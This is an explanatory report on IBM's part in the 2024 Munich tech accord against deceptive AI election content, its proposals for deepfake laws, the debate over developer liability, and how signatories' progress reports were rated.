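# IBM's deepfake policy advocacy and the 2024 Munich election AI accord

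## The Munich accord and what IBM agreed to

A deepfake is realistic audio, video or imagery, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they never did. On 16 February 2024, IBM signed the "Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections", also called the AI Elections Accord or the Munich accord. Twenty technology companies announced this voluntary pledge at the Munich Security Conference, a yearly gathering of political and security leaders. At the end of the month, IBM published a statement urging lawmakers to prohibit or penalise certain harmful uses of deepfakes.

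IBM was an odd fit for the accord, much of which concerns companies that run large social networks or give the public tools for generating pictures and voices. IBM runs no such network and sells software, hardware and consulting mainly to other organisations. IBM's commitments under the accord therefore depend on its exact wording and on what the company's products could generate in 2024.

### The fakes of January 2024

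On the evening of 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of people in the state received an automated call in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice, urging them to "save your vote for the November election". The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, traced the calls to a political consultant, Steve Kramer. According to the FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), Kramer wrote the script, including the Biden catchphrase "malarkey", and an acquaintance turned it into a recording with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company. The recording cost $150. A calling firm then placed 9,581 calls, which displayed the phone number of a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden.

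The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September for using a false caller ID, under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which applies regardless of a call's content. Eight days before the Munich announcement, the FCC had confirmed that existing limits on calls with an "artificial or prerecorded voice" cover AI-generated voices. That ruling did not cover fake audio on social media or in campaign advertisements, as the Associated Press reporters O'Brien and Swenson (2024) noted in *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI*.

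Later in January, pornographic deepfake images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on the social network X. X blocked some searches for her name, but searches with the name in quotation marks still worked, the Associated Press reported in *X blocks some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images circulate* (2024). One image drew 47 million views before X suspended the account that posted it, according to a New York Times count cited in Reuters' *Taylor Swift searches blocked on X after fake explicit images spread*. The Munich accord does not cover such images, because Swift was neither a candidate nor an election official. They are relevant to IBM's late February statement, which addressed both sexual and election deepfakes.

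### What the signatories promised

The accord covers "deceptive AI election content". The full text, the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), defines this as convincing AI-generated audio, video or images that either fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of a candidate, election official or other key figure in an election, or give voters false information about when, where or how they can vote. The Biden robocall falls into the first category. The definition doesn't mention written text, so a chatbot that types out the wrong polling date falls outside it. "Cheapfakes", the accord's word for fakes made by traditional editing, are also outside it, although the signatories acknowledged that these can do similar harm.

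Seven goals head the list of promises: prevention, provenance, detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Provenance means information attached to a file, such as a watermark or signed metadata, that shows where the file came from and whether AI made it. Responsive protection is a quick and proportionate reaction when a fake appears, and resilience covers defensive tools and AI literacy. Under these goals the companies made eight commitments:

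1. Develop and implement technology against the risk. This includes supporting tools that identify AI-generated media or certify authentic media, continuing to invest in provenance, and "working toward" machine-readable labels on realistic media that users generate with the models the accord covers.
2. Assess those models for the risks they may present.
3. Seek to detect deceptive AI election content on the company's own online distribution platforms.
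4. Seek to "appropriately address" what the company detects there, while safeguarding satire, art, education and political expression.
5. Share best practices with other companies, and explore ways to share tools and technical signals.
6. Be open with the public about how the company handles such content, for instance by publishing its policies.
7. Continue to engage with civil society organisations, academics and other experts.
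8. Support public awareness, for instance through education campaigns or open-source tools.

Most of this wording requires effort but not results. A platform that seeks to detect fakes meets its commitment even if it finds none. Companies would only be "working toward" labels on generated media, and only "as appropriate". Under the prevention goal, signatories would be "researching, investing in, and/or deploying" reasonable precautions, and the "and/or" lets a company satisfy the goal with research alone. The promises to assess models and inform the public are worded more firmly, but the accord sets no standard for the assessments and no date for publication. It has no numerical targets, outside auditor or penalty.

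The companies did not commit to banning or removing deepfakes, as O'Brien and Swenson noted. Much of the accord described efforts already under way, according to Michigan Public's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024). Nick Clegg, then president of global affairs at Meta, defended the loose terms, telling the Associated Press that each company had its own content policies and that the accord was not an attempt to "impose a straitjacket on everybody".

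The commitments also applied only "through 2024", so they lapsed on 31 December of that year. The seven goals have no date of their own, but the accord sets out no steps toward them after 2024.

### The signatories and IBM's launch statement

The launch press release, the AI Elections Accord's *Technology Industry to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), lists 20 original signatories. Meta, TikTok, X, Snap and LinkedIn run social platforms. OpenAI, Stability AI and ElevenLabs make generative AI, and ElevenLabs' software had produced the fake Biden voice a month earlier. Others, such as the chip designer Arm, had a less obvious role, so IBM was not the only signatory without a social network. Midjourney, a popular image generator, did not sign. The final list of 27, the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*, adds Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research,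 NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. Zefr's own notice dates from October 2024. If the company joined then, its commitments ran for three months at most.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, gave the company's statement at the launch. She said that disinformation campaigns were nothing new, but that in a year of so many elections "concrete, cooperative measures are needed" against the greater risks of AI-generated deception (Munich Security Conference, 2024). She added that by signing, IBM had "reaffirmed our commitment to ensuring safe, trustworthy, and ethical AI", wording that implies the signature continued existing policy. She named no IBM product, rule or planned action. Meta's and Microsoft's executives were about as general, while OpenAI's at least mentioned enforcing policies against abuse. The accord's text is therefore the only guide to what IBM agreed to do.

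### Whether the accord covered IBM's products

The accord's passage on scope largely determines what IBM agreed to. It covers deceptive content that people create through a signatory's "publicly accessible, large-scale platforms or open foundational models", or that spreads on a signatory's large social or publishing platforms. (An open foundational model is a large AI model that anyone can download and developers can adapt to many tasks.) The passage excludes models and demos meant for research or for "primarily business-to-business (or 'enterprise') uses", on the ground that these present different risks. The accord defines neither "large-scale" nor "primarily".

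IBM's most obvious candidate is Granite, its family of openly licensed models. IBM (2024) released the third generation on 21 October 2024 for free download under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the models. On that basis they are open foundation models. But IBM described them in the announcement's headline as "Built for Business" and recommended them for corporate work such as summarising and classifying documents. The accord has no rule for a model that is both open to everyone and aimed at businesses.

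The gap hardly matters for Granite, because the models could not produce the content in question. The October release consisted of language models, "guardrail" models that check prompts and answers for harmful material, and time-series models that forecast numbers. NVIDIA's *IBM's New Granite 3.0 Generative AI Models Are Small* describes the two main language models as text-only. Such a model could have written Kramer's script but could not have generated the audio. IBM planned to add "multi-modal document understanding", which means reading images, not making them. The first Granite model that could take in images reached customers on 26 February 2025, when IBM (2025) announced Granite 3.2. That model also answered in text, and the commitments had lapsed by then.

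Much the same holds for watsonx.ai, the cloud service on which IBM's customers run Granite and other companies' models. IBM's *What's new for watsonx as a Service*, a dated log of changes, records what the company added during 2024:

- models that write text or code;
- embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search;
- forecasting models;
- from September, several models that accept an image and reply in text, such as Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models and Mistral's Pixtral 12B.

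None of the log's 2024 entries describes a model that generates images, video or speech. In April 2024, Calvesbert (2024), a vice president for the watsonx platform, and a co-author described IBM's roadmap for the year, which included audio and image models. The image part of that plan appears in the log only as models that read images.

From 3 September 2024, customers could upload their own models to watsonx.ai, which was the one remaining way an image generator might in principle have run there. The log contains no evidence that this happened. The software IBM added for uploaded models that October suited large language models, and the model types it added in January 2025 were also language models. A company running its own model on a paid business cloud also looks like the enterprise use that the accord excludes.

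Speech is the exception, because IBM did sell realistic synthetic voices in 2024. IBM Text to Speech, an older cloud service, turns written text into spoken audio. According to the release notes in its product guide, IBM (2026), the company made its "expressive" American voices faster in January 2024, then added a Latin American Spanish voice in May and a British one in December. It described the new voices as natural-sounding and ready for production use. A stock voice is poorly suited to impersonating a particular candidate, but the part of the accord's definition that covers false voting information doesn't require impersonation. A convincing synthetic recording that gives the wrong election day would meet it. The 2026 guide also says that premium customers can get a custom voice trained on as little as one hour of recordings, but it is unclear whether IBM sold that option in 2024.

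The accord's enterprise exclusion probably covers Text to Speech, though a reader who gave more weight to public access could reasonably disagree. Text to Speech is not an open model, so it would be in scope only if it counted as a publicly accessible, large-scale platform. IBM's current product page offers a free tier of 10,000 characters a month, and Kramer's script ran to roughly 600, so if the 2024 terms were similar, access was no great obstacle. But the same page promotes the service for call centres and customer helplines, and the exclusion depends on a model's purpose, regardless of who can sign up.

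### The commitments that could reach IBM

The promises to detect and address fakes apply to a signatory's online distribution platforms, so they required almost nothing of a company without a large public one. The promises on labelling and risk assessment apply only to models in scope. If Granite is in scope, IBM had to assess its risks, though a short assessment would have been enough for models that produce only text. If Text to Speech is in scope, IBM had to examine how someone might use it to mislead voters and work toward marking its audio as synthetic. If the enterprise exclusion covers both products, neither promise applied to them.

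The other commitments have no such condition. Any signatory could support research on detection and provenance, share practices with other companies, consult outside experts or help educate the public, and IBM could have done all of this without changing a product. A company with no election fakes to handle has little to report under the transparency commitment, but the accord accepts news of provenance research as one way of meeting it.

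Both the conference's launch page and the press release add that the commitments apply "where they are relevant for services each company provides", wording that the accord itself does not contain. On the more natural reading, IBM was still bound, until the end of 2024, to contribute something to research, cooperation between companies and public education, but could decide how much. A strict reading might excuse IBM even from these general promises, because none of them concerns a service that IBM sold, but it would also mean that Arm, which designs chips, had agreed to nothing.

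## IBM's case for laws against harmful uses

IBM published *Here's what policymakers can do about deepfakes, right now* on 29 February 2024, 13 days after the Munich accord was announced. Christina Montgomery, who had spoken for IBM at the accord's launch, wrote it with Joshua New, a senior fellow at the IBM Policy Lab, the in-house group that writes the company's public policy proposals. They wrote that deepfakes needed both technical and legal solutions. For the technical side they pointed to voluntary pledges: the Munich accord, a set of commitments to the White House and a Canadian code of conduct. Most of the statement set out what IBM wanted from lawmakers on elections, creators and privacy.

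### What IBM asked lawmakers to do

The election harms they described, false voting information and faked candidates, closely match the accord's definition. They asked lawmakers to prohibit the distribution of "materially deceptive" election deepfakes, which would make whoever spreads one liable. They also suggested letting candidates sue for damages, or have the material removed, when a fake of them appears in political advertising or fundraising. They cited a US bill, the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, as an example of the prohibition they wanted, but did not say that IBM supported it.

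For musicians, actors and other creators, the harm is mostly commercial. A deepfake can put a performer's face on a misleading advertisement or a scam, or take away paid work. Montgomery and New wanted to hold people liable for producing unauthorised deepfakes of creators' performances, and platforms liable if they "knowingly disseminate" them. Their other US proposals target only the people who make or spread fakes. Some jurisdictions already ban commercial use of a person's likeness without permission, but few of those laws explicitly cover digital replicas (computer-generated versions of a real person's voice or appearance) or use after the person's death. IBM therefore "supports the NO FAKES Act", which would give people federal protection against replicas made without their consent.

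On privacy, IBM's statement addressed non-consensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual or nude images shared without the consent of the person shown. It called for criminal and civil liability for people who distribute such images, or threaten to, whether the images are real or AI-generated, with especially severe penalties when the victim is a minor. The wording doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private, and it puts no duty on platforms. IBM gave its firmest backing here, urging legislators to act "now by supporting and passing" the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. IBM had not publicly endorsed that bill before, according to Nextgov's *IBM calls for stricter regulatory posture on deepfakes*.

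IBM was more comfortable with duties on platforms in Europe. Montgomery and New said IBM had been "supportive" of the EU's Digital Services Act, which makes large internet platforms responsible for moderating content, and noted new European Commission guidelines on election risks for consumer-facing platforms. They said IBM had also long supported the EU AI Act, which requires disclosure when certain content is not authentic. They asked officials to pay particular attention to intimate deepfakes when implementing the AI Act.

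IBM's February statement stopped short of calling for the election bill to be passed, but an April 2024 article by Montgomery made that call. *IBM's AI Ethics Governance Approach to Deepfakes*, written for BSA, a trade group for business-software companies, said the United States could achieve the ban IBM wanted "by passing" the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act.

### Where the argument came from

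IBM calls its approach "precision regulation", meaning rules that target particular harmful uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. The company was using the phrase by July 2019, in a post about Section 230, the US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. IBM proposed that platforms should keep this protection only if they took "reasonable care" to curb unlawful use of their services. Ryan Hagemann, who wrote the post, added that responsibility should rest with the companies that had "the greatest practical ability to take action", rather than with every firm remotely connected to the internet's value chain.

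Montgomery applied the idea to AI when she appeared before a Senate subcommittee in May 2023. In *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, Montgomery (2023) wrote that a wrench can help assemble a desk or an aeroplane, but the rules for those products don't depend mainly on the wrench. Likewise, a voice model can narrate an audiobook or impersonate a candidate, and in IBM's view the law should address the impersonation.

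Senator Richard Durbin then asked in writing whether AI needed a new liability framework, as OpenAI's Sam Altman had told the same hearing. Montgomery (2023), in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery*, said it did not, because judges could handle most cases with existing common law, the rules that courts develop case by case. But she also said that Section 230's protections should not extend to AI. Together, these answers would leave the maker of an AI tool open to ordinary lawsuits, without special immunity or duties.

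In the same answers, she asked for enforcement by regulators "rather than through a private right of action" (a right for individuals to sue). The deepfake statement departs from that general preference by favouring letting both candidates and victims of intimate imagery claim damages.

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, went further than Montgomery on developer liability. One of three principles he set out in Inquirer Business' *How governments and companies should advance trusted AI* (2023) was "Make AI creators and deployers accountable, not immune to liability." He said, for example, that a developer whose financial algorithm promotes fraud should be liable for the harm. In an interview that month for POLITICO's *IBM CEO: Washington should hold tech firms accountable for AI* (2023), he called for holding developers to account when flaws in their systems cause real-world harm. The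 deepfake statement, less than five months later, proposed no liability for developers. It said that technology companies had a responsibility to pursue solutions, but its examples were the voluntary pledges.

### The case for duties along the supply chain

Billions of people can now make a deepfake, but only a few companies build the powerful models behind the convincing ones. Miotti and Wasil (2024), in *Combatting deepfakes*, written for the campaign group Control AI, start from that imbalance. A law that punishes only the people who make fakes has to find them first, among an enormous number of suspects. A fake can spread hundreds of thousands of times before a platform detects it, and nobody can recall software that people have already downloaded. They conclude that the law has to make deepfakes hard to create, as well as illegal, through duties at each stage:

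- Model developers would have to design models that resist making deepfakes, show that users can't easily get round the safeguards, and keep illegal material out of the training data.
- Model providers, which offer models to the public, would have to monitor users and cut off those trying to make deepfakes.
- Compute providers, which rent out the computing power, would have the same duty. Miotti and Wasil name IBM Cloud as an example, alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Google.
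- People who create or spread deepfakes would face both prosecution and lawsuits.

Companies would be liable only for negligence, so a firm that took reasonable steps would not be liable for a fake that got through. Miotti and Wasil also respond to the wrench analogy. Manufacturers of GPS chips must make them stop working above certain speeds, to keep them out of weapons, and banks must verify their customers' identities and watch for money laundering. In both cases, the law regulates the supplier of a general-purpose product because the supplier is well placed to block a dangerous use.

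The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on AI risks, turned the idea into amendments, two of them to bills that IBM had backed. The institute's *Amending Deepfake Legislative Proposals* (2024) proposes letting a victim of intimate imagery sue an AI developer or provider that intentionally or negligently failed to take reasonable measures against such use. The tougher amendment to the NO FAKES Act would create liability for offering the public an AI system that can produce unauthorised replicas "without extraordinary effort", with no explicit defence for a company that took care. Representative Joe Morelle, who introduced the intimate-images bill, later told the House that developers "should be held liable", according to Cumming's report for the institute, *US House of Representatives call for legal liability on Deepfakes* (2024).

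If IBM is right that common law can handle most AI harms, these amendments are unnecessary. The most detailed examination of that question is *Deepfake Liability*, by the law professors and researchers Gordon-Tapiero, Kaplan and Parchomovsky (2026), who want developers to be liable. They argue that courts could treat an image generator without basic safeguards as a defectively designed product. They write that the people who misuse it are hard to identify and usually can't pay damages, while the developer profits from the tool, knows about the abuse and could reduce it. They compare the developer to someone who leaves a loaded gun in a playground and is responsible even though a child pulls the trigger. A developer could avoid liability by making sexual images traceable to the user, or by preventing the tool from depicting identifiable people.

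They admit that such lawsuits face obstacles even for sexual deepfakes. A company can argue that the user caused the harm, and courts seldom award product-liability damages for distress without physical injury. They are much more pessimistic about political deepfakes. Political speech has the strongest constitutional protection, and "harm to democracy" has no particular victim, so they expect courts to find that developers owe no duty of care. This seems more convincing for misled voters than for a candidate whose voice someone has cloned, because the candidate is an identifiable victim. If they are right, IBM's reliance on existing law leaves a gap in the area that the Munich accord was about.

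The supply-chain plan has its own serious problem with openly released models. Miotti and Wasil expect that under their rules people could use deepfake technology only through services that a company controls and can withdraw. That would rule out releasing a capable voice or image model for download, and it would do nothing about copies people already have. IBM publishes open models and opposes rules that would restrict them. According to Nextgov, Chris Padilla, IBM's vice president for government affairs, summed up the company's policy to reporters as "regulate risk, promote open source and have accountability".

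Supporters of developer liability also disagree about watermarks. Gordon-Tapiero and colleagues treat them as a leading way to trace a fake to its maker. Miotti and Wasil cite research showing that a determined user can remove them, and add that a label does little to help a woman depicted in a fake pornographic video. Their doubts also apply to the labelling work that IBM and the other signatories promised in Munich.

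### A cloned candidate's voice

Suppose a consultant wants to damage a candidate for the US Senate. An acquaintance clones the candidate's voice with a commercial service that runs on a rented cloud, and produces a recording in which she admits to taking bribes. The consultant runs it as an advertisement on a social network. For the table, suppose also that lawmakers have adopted everything each side asked for in early 2024 and that no free-speech exception applies.

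| Who | IBM's proposals | Miotti and Wasil's proposals |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant | Liable for distributing a deceptive election deepfake | Criminal and civil liability |
| The acquaintance | Liable under the NO FAKES Act for producing an unauthorised replica | Criminal and civil liability |
| The social network | Liable under the NO FAKES Act if it knows the replica is unauthorised | No separate new duty, though they praise a UK law that makes platforms tackle illegal content |
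| The voice-cloning company | No new duty; the candidate would have to rely on existing law | Liable if it failed to take reasonable steps, such as monitoring users |
| The cloud company | No new duty | Liable if it failed to take reasonable steps |

The two schemes treat the consultant and the acquaintance similarly but differ over the companies whose products they used. In the New Hampshire case, IBM's approach would have concentrated on Steve Kramer, whom the FCC traced and fined. Miotti and Wasil would also have asked whether ElevenLabs had done enough to stop a customer from cloning the president's voice. In polling of Americans that Cumming cites, 66% supported holding ElevenLabs liable for the call and 14% opposed it.

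### IBM's commercial interest

IBM's proposals would have placed very little burden on the company. They put liability on individuals and on platforms that host other people's posts, and IBM has no large platform of that kind. The supply-chain rules would have required IBM to monitor IBM Cloud customers and possibly add safeguards to its synthetic voices.

Critics had noticed a similar pattern in 2019. Nix (2019) reported in *IBM Joins Call to Trim Liability Shield* that IBM's plan for Section 230 would mostly affect social media and mean fewer changes for IBM itself. A harsher article from the technology blog Techdirt, *IBM's Ridiculous Opportunism* (2019), accused the company of sacrificing the law to sell content filters.

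Krishna told POLITICO that developer liability would expose IBM to legal risk, but that the risk was limited because IBM mainly builds models for other companies, which have a financial interest in obeying the law. That argument is reasonable for corporate customers under contract, but weaker for a model that anyone can download or a voice service with a free tier.

There is also evidence that IBM accepted some legal risk. *Senators Introduce the NO FAKES Act* (2024), from the industry group Chamber of Progress, warned that the bill would make cloud services liable for users' replicas and expose AI developers to "a flood of lawsuits". It compared the bill to punishing pen manufacturers for forged signatures, much like Montgomery's point about the wrench. IBM supported the bill anyway. Precision regulation was IBM's policy years before voice cloning became an election problem, so the company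 did not invent it to avoid deepfake rules.

The better objection is that IBM did not follow its own principle far enough. If responsibility belongs with whoever has the greatest practical ability to act, a company that hosts a voice-cloning service obviously qualifies, because it can see the account, the voice sample and the script before anyone hears the recording. A cloud company that only rents out processors sees much less, so the principle gives less support to the compute duties that would have affected IBM most. IBM had already accepted supplier duties for facial recognition. In IBM's *"Precision Regulation" and Facial Recognition*, Montgomery and Hagemann wrote that providers must make sure they don't facilitate human rights abuses, and called for export controls on systems that match faces against a database. IBM didn't explain in its deepfake statement why voice and image generators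 should be treated more lightly.

### IBM's position in 2025 and 2026

IBM still argues for regulating uses, but it has since endorsed laws that go somewhat further than its 2024 statement. In 2025 it was among more than 120 organisations supporting the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to a press release carried by Capitol Releases. The law requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate imagery after a victim reports it, which IBM had not asked for in its deepfake statement.

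IBM also endorsed the version of the NO FAKES Act that senators introduced in April 2025, according to Office of Senator Amy Klobuchar's *Klobuchar, Coons, Blackburn and Colleagues Reintroduce Bipartisan NO FAKES Act*. It would let people seek damages from those who make or distribute AI models "designed specifically" to create harmful replicas, according to Human Artistry Campaign's *@Human_Artistry Campaign Endorses NO FAKES Act to Protect Personhood from AI* (2025). This endorsement is the closest IBM has come to backing developer liability for deepfakes, but the provision probably wouldn't cover general-purpose voice generators. The Future of Life Institute had criticised a similar "primary purpose" test in another bill for that reason. IBM was still listed as an endorser in June 2026, in Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and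 Creators from Deepfakes* (2026).

On AI law in general, Krishna has put more weight on existing rules. Asked in October 2025 what the federal government should regulate, he said in Axios' *IBM CEO Arvind Krishna on AI policy* (2025) that laws on mail fraud and consumer protection could already catch people who deliberately misuse AI. He still wanted federal legislation, and regretted that Congress had not passed a moratorium on state AI laws. Montgomery's 2023 answers had likewise favoured common law and federal rules that override state ones.

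IBM's own stake in the question has grown, however. In March 2026, it announced in *Enterprise AI Finds its Voice* that it was bringing ElevenLabs' text-to-speech to watsonx Orchestrate, its platform for running AI agents. A law that held voice-model providers responsible for misuse could therefore affect IBM more directly than in 2024, when its main exposure was its own catalogue of stock voices.

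## Whether the pledge changed what IBM and other companies did

US Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, backed the Munich accord on the day it was announced and called for urgent action on election deepfakes (*Statement of U.S. Sens. Mark R. Warner and Lindsey Graham*, 2024). Christoph Heusgen, chairman of the Munich Security Conference, called the accord a "crucial step" in the AI Elections Accord press release. Free Press, a US group that campaigns on media policy, considered it a voluntary promise that nobody could enforce.

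The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, praised the companies but asked how the public would know whether the pledge was "anything more than PR window-dressing", as its *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) recalled. The accord didn't require signatories to report on their progress, but they had three chances to do so: a letter from Warner in May 2024, a page on the accord's website in September, and a request from the Brennan Center in December. Of these, IBM answered only Warner's letter.

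### IBM's reply to Senator Warner

Senator Mark Warner, who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, wrote to all 26 companies that had signed the accord by mid-May and gave them ten days to answer nine questions. His office published the letter in *Senate Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through On Commitments* (2024). He asked whether companies attached provenance signals to media made with their products, and whether their licences required firms building on those products to do the same. He also asked what they had done to educate voters, help journalists verify media, work with candidates and develop detection tools. Three of the questions applied only to companies with social media or other distribution platforms, so IBM could reasonably have skipped those.

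Twenty companies replied, including IBM, according to the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024). Warner thanked them for their "thoughtful engagement" but criticized "a very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing" in how they enforced their policies. He also said few gave victims of impersonation a clear way to report it.

IBM's reply fits that complaint. Nearly everything in the Brennan Center's commitment-by-commitment summary of it is a general AI programme with no stated connection to elections. On provenance, for instance, IBM cited its work with 18 other companies on standards that help organisations judge whether data is suitable and trustworthy, which is not what the accord meant by provenance.

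IBM's other examples included:

- detection features in watsonx.governance, its software for overseeing AI systems
- its open-source "360" toolkits, which developers use to check models for problems such as bias
- a technology ethics lab that it co-founded with the University of Notre Dame
- SkillsBuild, its public training programme
- its membership of two industry groups, the AI Alliance and the Data & Trust Alliance.

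Several of these are older than the accord. IBM released the first of the 360 toolkits in 2018, announced the Notre Dame lab in 2020 and launched the AI Alliance with Meta in December 2023. The summary doesn't mention any project that IBM started because of the accord. A month before Warner wrote, Montgomery's article for BSA cited IBM's signing of the accord as part of the company's approach to trustworthy AI.

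### What other signatories reported

The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024) includes updates from fourteen companies, but not from IBM. The most useful comparison is GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub pointed out that it was neither a general social network nor a media generator, so it was about as peripheral to the problem as IBM. But in April 2024 it banned projects for making synthetic disinformation or non-consensual intimate imagery, said the ban was in line with its commitments under the accord, and took action against some of the projects it hosted.

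LinkedIn began labelling images and videos that carry Content Credentials, an open standard for provenance metadata, and it too tied the change to the accord. Microsoft worked with another signatory, Truepic, on an app that let campaigns and newsrooms certify their own media, and set up a $2 million fund with OpenAI for AI education. These steps are the best evidence that the accord changed anything, because the companies took them after signing and some of the projects brought signatories together.

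It's still hard to know how much the accord changed what companies did. Meta's entry included a disclosure rule for political advertisers that had started in January 2024, before the accord. ElevenLabs described new tools to stop people cloning politicians' voices, but the Biden robocall had already given it strong reason to build them.

Modest work was also enough for an entry. LG AI Research counted a text assistant for LG's own employees as progress because the assistant cites its sources. IBM could easily have submitted something equally modest.

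### How the Brennan Center scored IBM

In December 2024 the Brennan Center asked all 27 signatories for more information, and 12 replied. It then rated each company on each of the eight commitments, once for each of the three reporting occasions, and used the best of the three ratings as a composite. IBM's later silence therefore did not lower its composite, which is the score for its letter to Warner.

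The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the ratings. A company "met" a commitment if it described specific actions that covered most of the accord's examples, and "partially met" it if its account was vague or incomplete. The researchers read the companies' replies and the web pages linked in them, assumed good faith, and did not independently verify the claims.

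About two-thirds of the lowest ratings, "Commitment not met or no information provided", went to companies that had submitted no report on that occasion. The rest went to companies whose report did not address the commitment, so the rating does not by itself show that a company failed to meet it.

The table gives the composite ratings for IBM, Google and Arm. "Exempt" means that the Brennan Center judged the commitment not applicable.

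| Commitment | What IBM cited | IBM | Google | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology against the risk | Data provenance standards | Partially met | Met | Met |
| Assessing models | Nothing | Not met | Met | Exempt |
| Detecting election fakes | watsonx.governance | Partially met | Met | Exempt |
| Addressing election fakes | Nothing | Not met | Met | Exempt |
| Cooperation between companies | 360 toolkits, industry groups | Met | Met | Partially met |
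| Transparency | 360 toolkits | Partially met | Met | Exempt |
| Engaging outside experts | Notre Dame lab, AI Alliance | Met | Met | Partially met |
| Public awareness | SkillsBuild, 360 toolkits | Partially met | Met | Not met |

IBM's two "not met" ratings mean that its letter left those subjects out. They don't show that IBM failed to test its models. Adobe and Microsoft got the same rating for assessing models, and IBM's letter covered six of the eight commitments, which was the average for replies to Warner.

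Google had much more to report, since it runs YouTube, sells political advertising and makes image generators. It told Warner about watermarks on AI-generated media, disclosure rules for election advertisers and €25 million for media literacy. Even so, "met" means only that Google fully reported what it had done.

Small differences in these scores don't mean much either. IBM's toolkits and group memberships earned it a "met" for cooperation. Amazon also listed several memberships but got "partially met" because it described no specific work beyond the memberships themselves.

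### Whether IBM deserved an exemption

The Brennan Center exempted a company from a commitment if the company had said the commitment didn't apply to it, or if its products gave it no reasonable way to fulfil the commitment. Arm and the security companies Gen and McAfee each got four exemptions. IBM got none, and neither did NetApp, a data storage company that submitted nothing and scored "not met" on all eight commitments.

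IBM could reasonably defend its record on addressing election fakes because it had no large platform for distributing content. The same defense applies to detection, for which the Brennan Center gave IBM partial credit based on software that has little to do with spotting fakes online.

The commitment to assess models is harder to judge. IBM could have argued that it had nothing to assess, given the enterprise exclusion and Granite's text-only output. But a short explanation of why Text to Speech was low-risk or out of scope would have been useful. The Brennan Center accepted companies' own statements about what applied to them, so one sentence in the letter would have been enough for an exemption. IBM received no exemption, which suggests that it didn't include such a sentence.

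With all three exemptions, IBM's record would be two met, three partially met and none missed, which looks much better but describes the same activity.

An exemption for transparency would be much harder to justify. A company can research watermarks or test a model without telling anyone, so its silence on those subjects proves little. But transparency means telling the public, and IBM passed up a free chance to do that on the accord's website. Rating this commitment "partially met" on the basis of a set of open-source toolkits seems generous.

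### What the 2024 elections show

In 2024, people in India and elsewhere used AI to make images and memes about political rivals, according to Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024* (2024). But the Brennan Center, which wanted stricter rules, found no direct evidence that AI disinformation had changed the result of any major election. The Abundance Institute, a think tank that promotes new technology, analysed media coverage of AI in the US campaign and found "no widespread effects on voter views or behavior".

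Media coverage is a weak measure of how fakes affected voters. It includes only the fakes that journalists noticed, so it might miss those that circulated in private messages. A reporter who debunks a recording also can't tell how many people believed it.

Spending on political advertising is a rough measure of one kind of AI content. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, put that year's total at more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure, which implies that US campaigns spent at most about $62,000 promoting AI-generated ads in the whole 2024 cycle. The 2024 figure leaves out unpaid posts and robocalls, and most of the ads may not have been deceptive, but it suggests that campaigns had barely started to use the technology.

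If few campaigns wanted to make AI ads in 2024, the companies' safeguards had little to stop, which is one reason not to credit the accord with a quiet year. The accord was not the only restraint. Sixteen states had passed laws on AI in elections, according to PolitiFact, and the FCC's limits on automated calls already applied to AI voices. The Abundance Institute also found that coverage of AI incidents often came with fact-checking.

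Nobody can show whether the accord worked or failed, because that would take evidence of whether signatories blocked fakes they would otherwise have let through. With no outside auditor, nobody collected that evidence in a form that allows comparison. There is little to assess for IBM in particular, because no IBM product is known to have generated a 2024 election deepfake and no IBM safeguard is known to have stopped one.

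### The 2026 midterms

The commitments expired almost two years before the 2026 midterms. On 16 March 2026, Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies asking for new measures before the vote, according to his office's *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026). He called the accord and similar voluntary efforts, together with state laws, "some of the only meaningful interventions" available.

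Warner did not write to IBM. Nine of the recipients had signed the 2024 accord, counting TikTok's US business. The others included Midjourney, Reddit and Elon Musk's company xAI. Warner gave no reason for leaving IBM out, but he was writing to social media firms, AI media generators and makers of editing software, and IBM doesn't clearly belong to any of those groups.

One of Warner's requests could still have affected IBM indirectly. He asked AI vendors to adopt licence terms requiring companies that resell or repackage their tools to attach provenance signals. ElevenLabs, whose voices IBM was adding to watsonx Orchestrate, received the letter. If ElevenLabs complied, IBM could end up with a contractual duty to label synthetic speech, a firmer commitment than any it made in Munich.

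In June, 24 civil society organisations tried to revive the accord with an open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). They asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the eight commitments for future elections and to publish what they did. They also wanted transparency reports before and after the November vote, and extra protections starting 90 days before it. Their wording implies that no renewal was in place by mid-June, and it is unclear whether any company agreed to one afterwards.

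The organisations also wrote that several platforms had rolled back their election programmes over the previous year and a half, roughly the period since the accord lapsed. The change of administration in Washington is at least as likely a cause as the end of a voluntary pledge. Still, the rollbacks suggest that the accord did little to make those programmes last.

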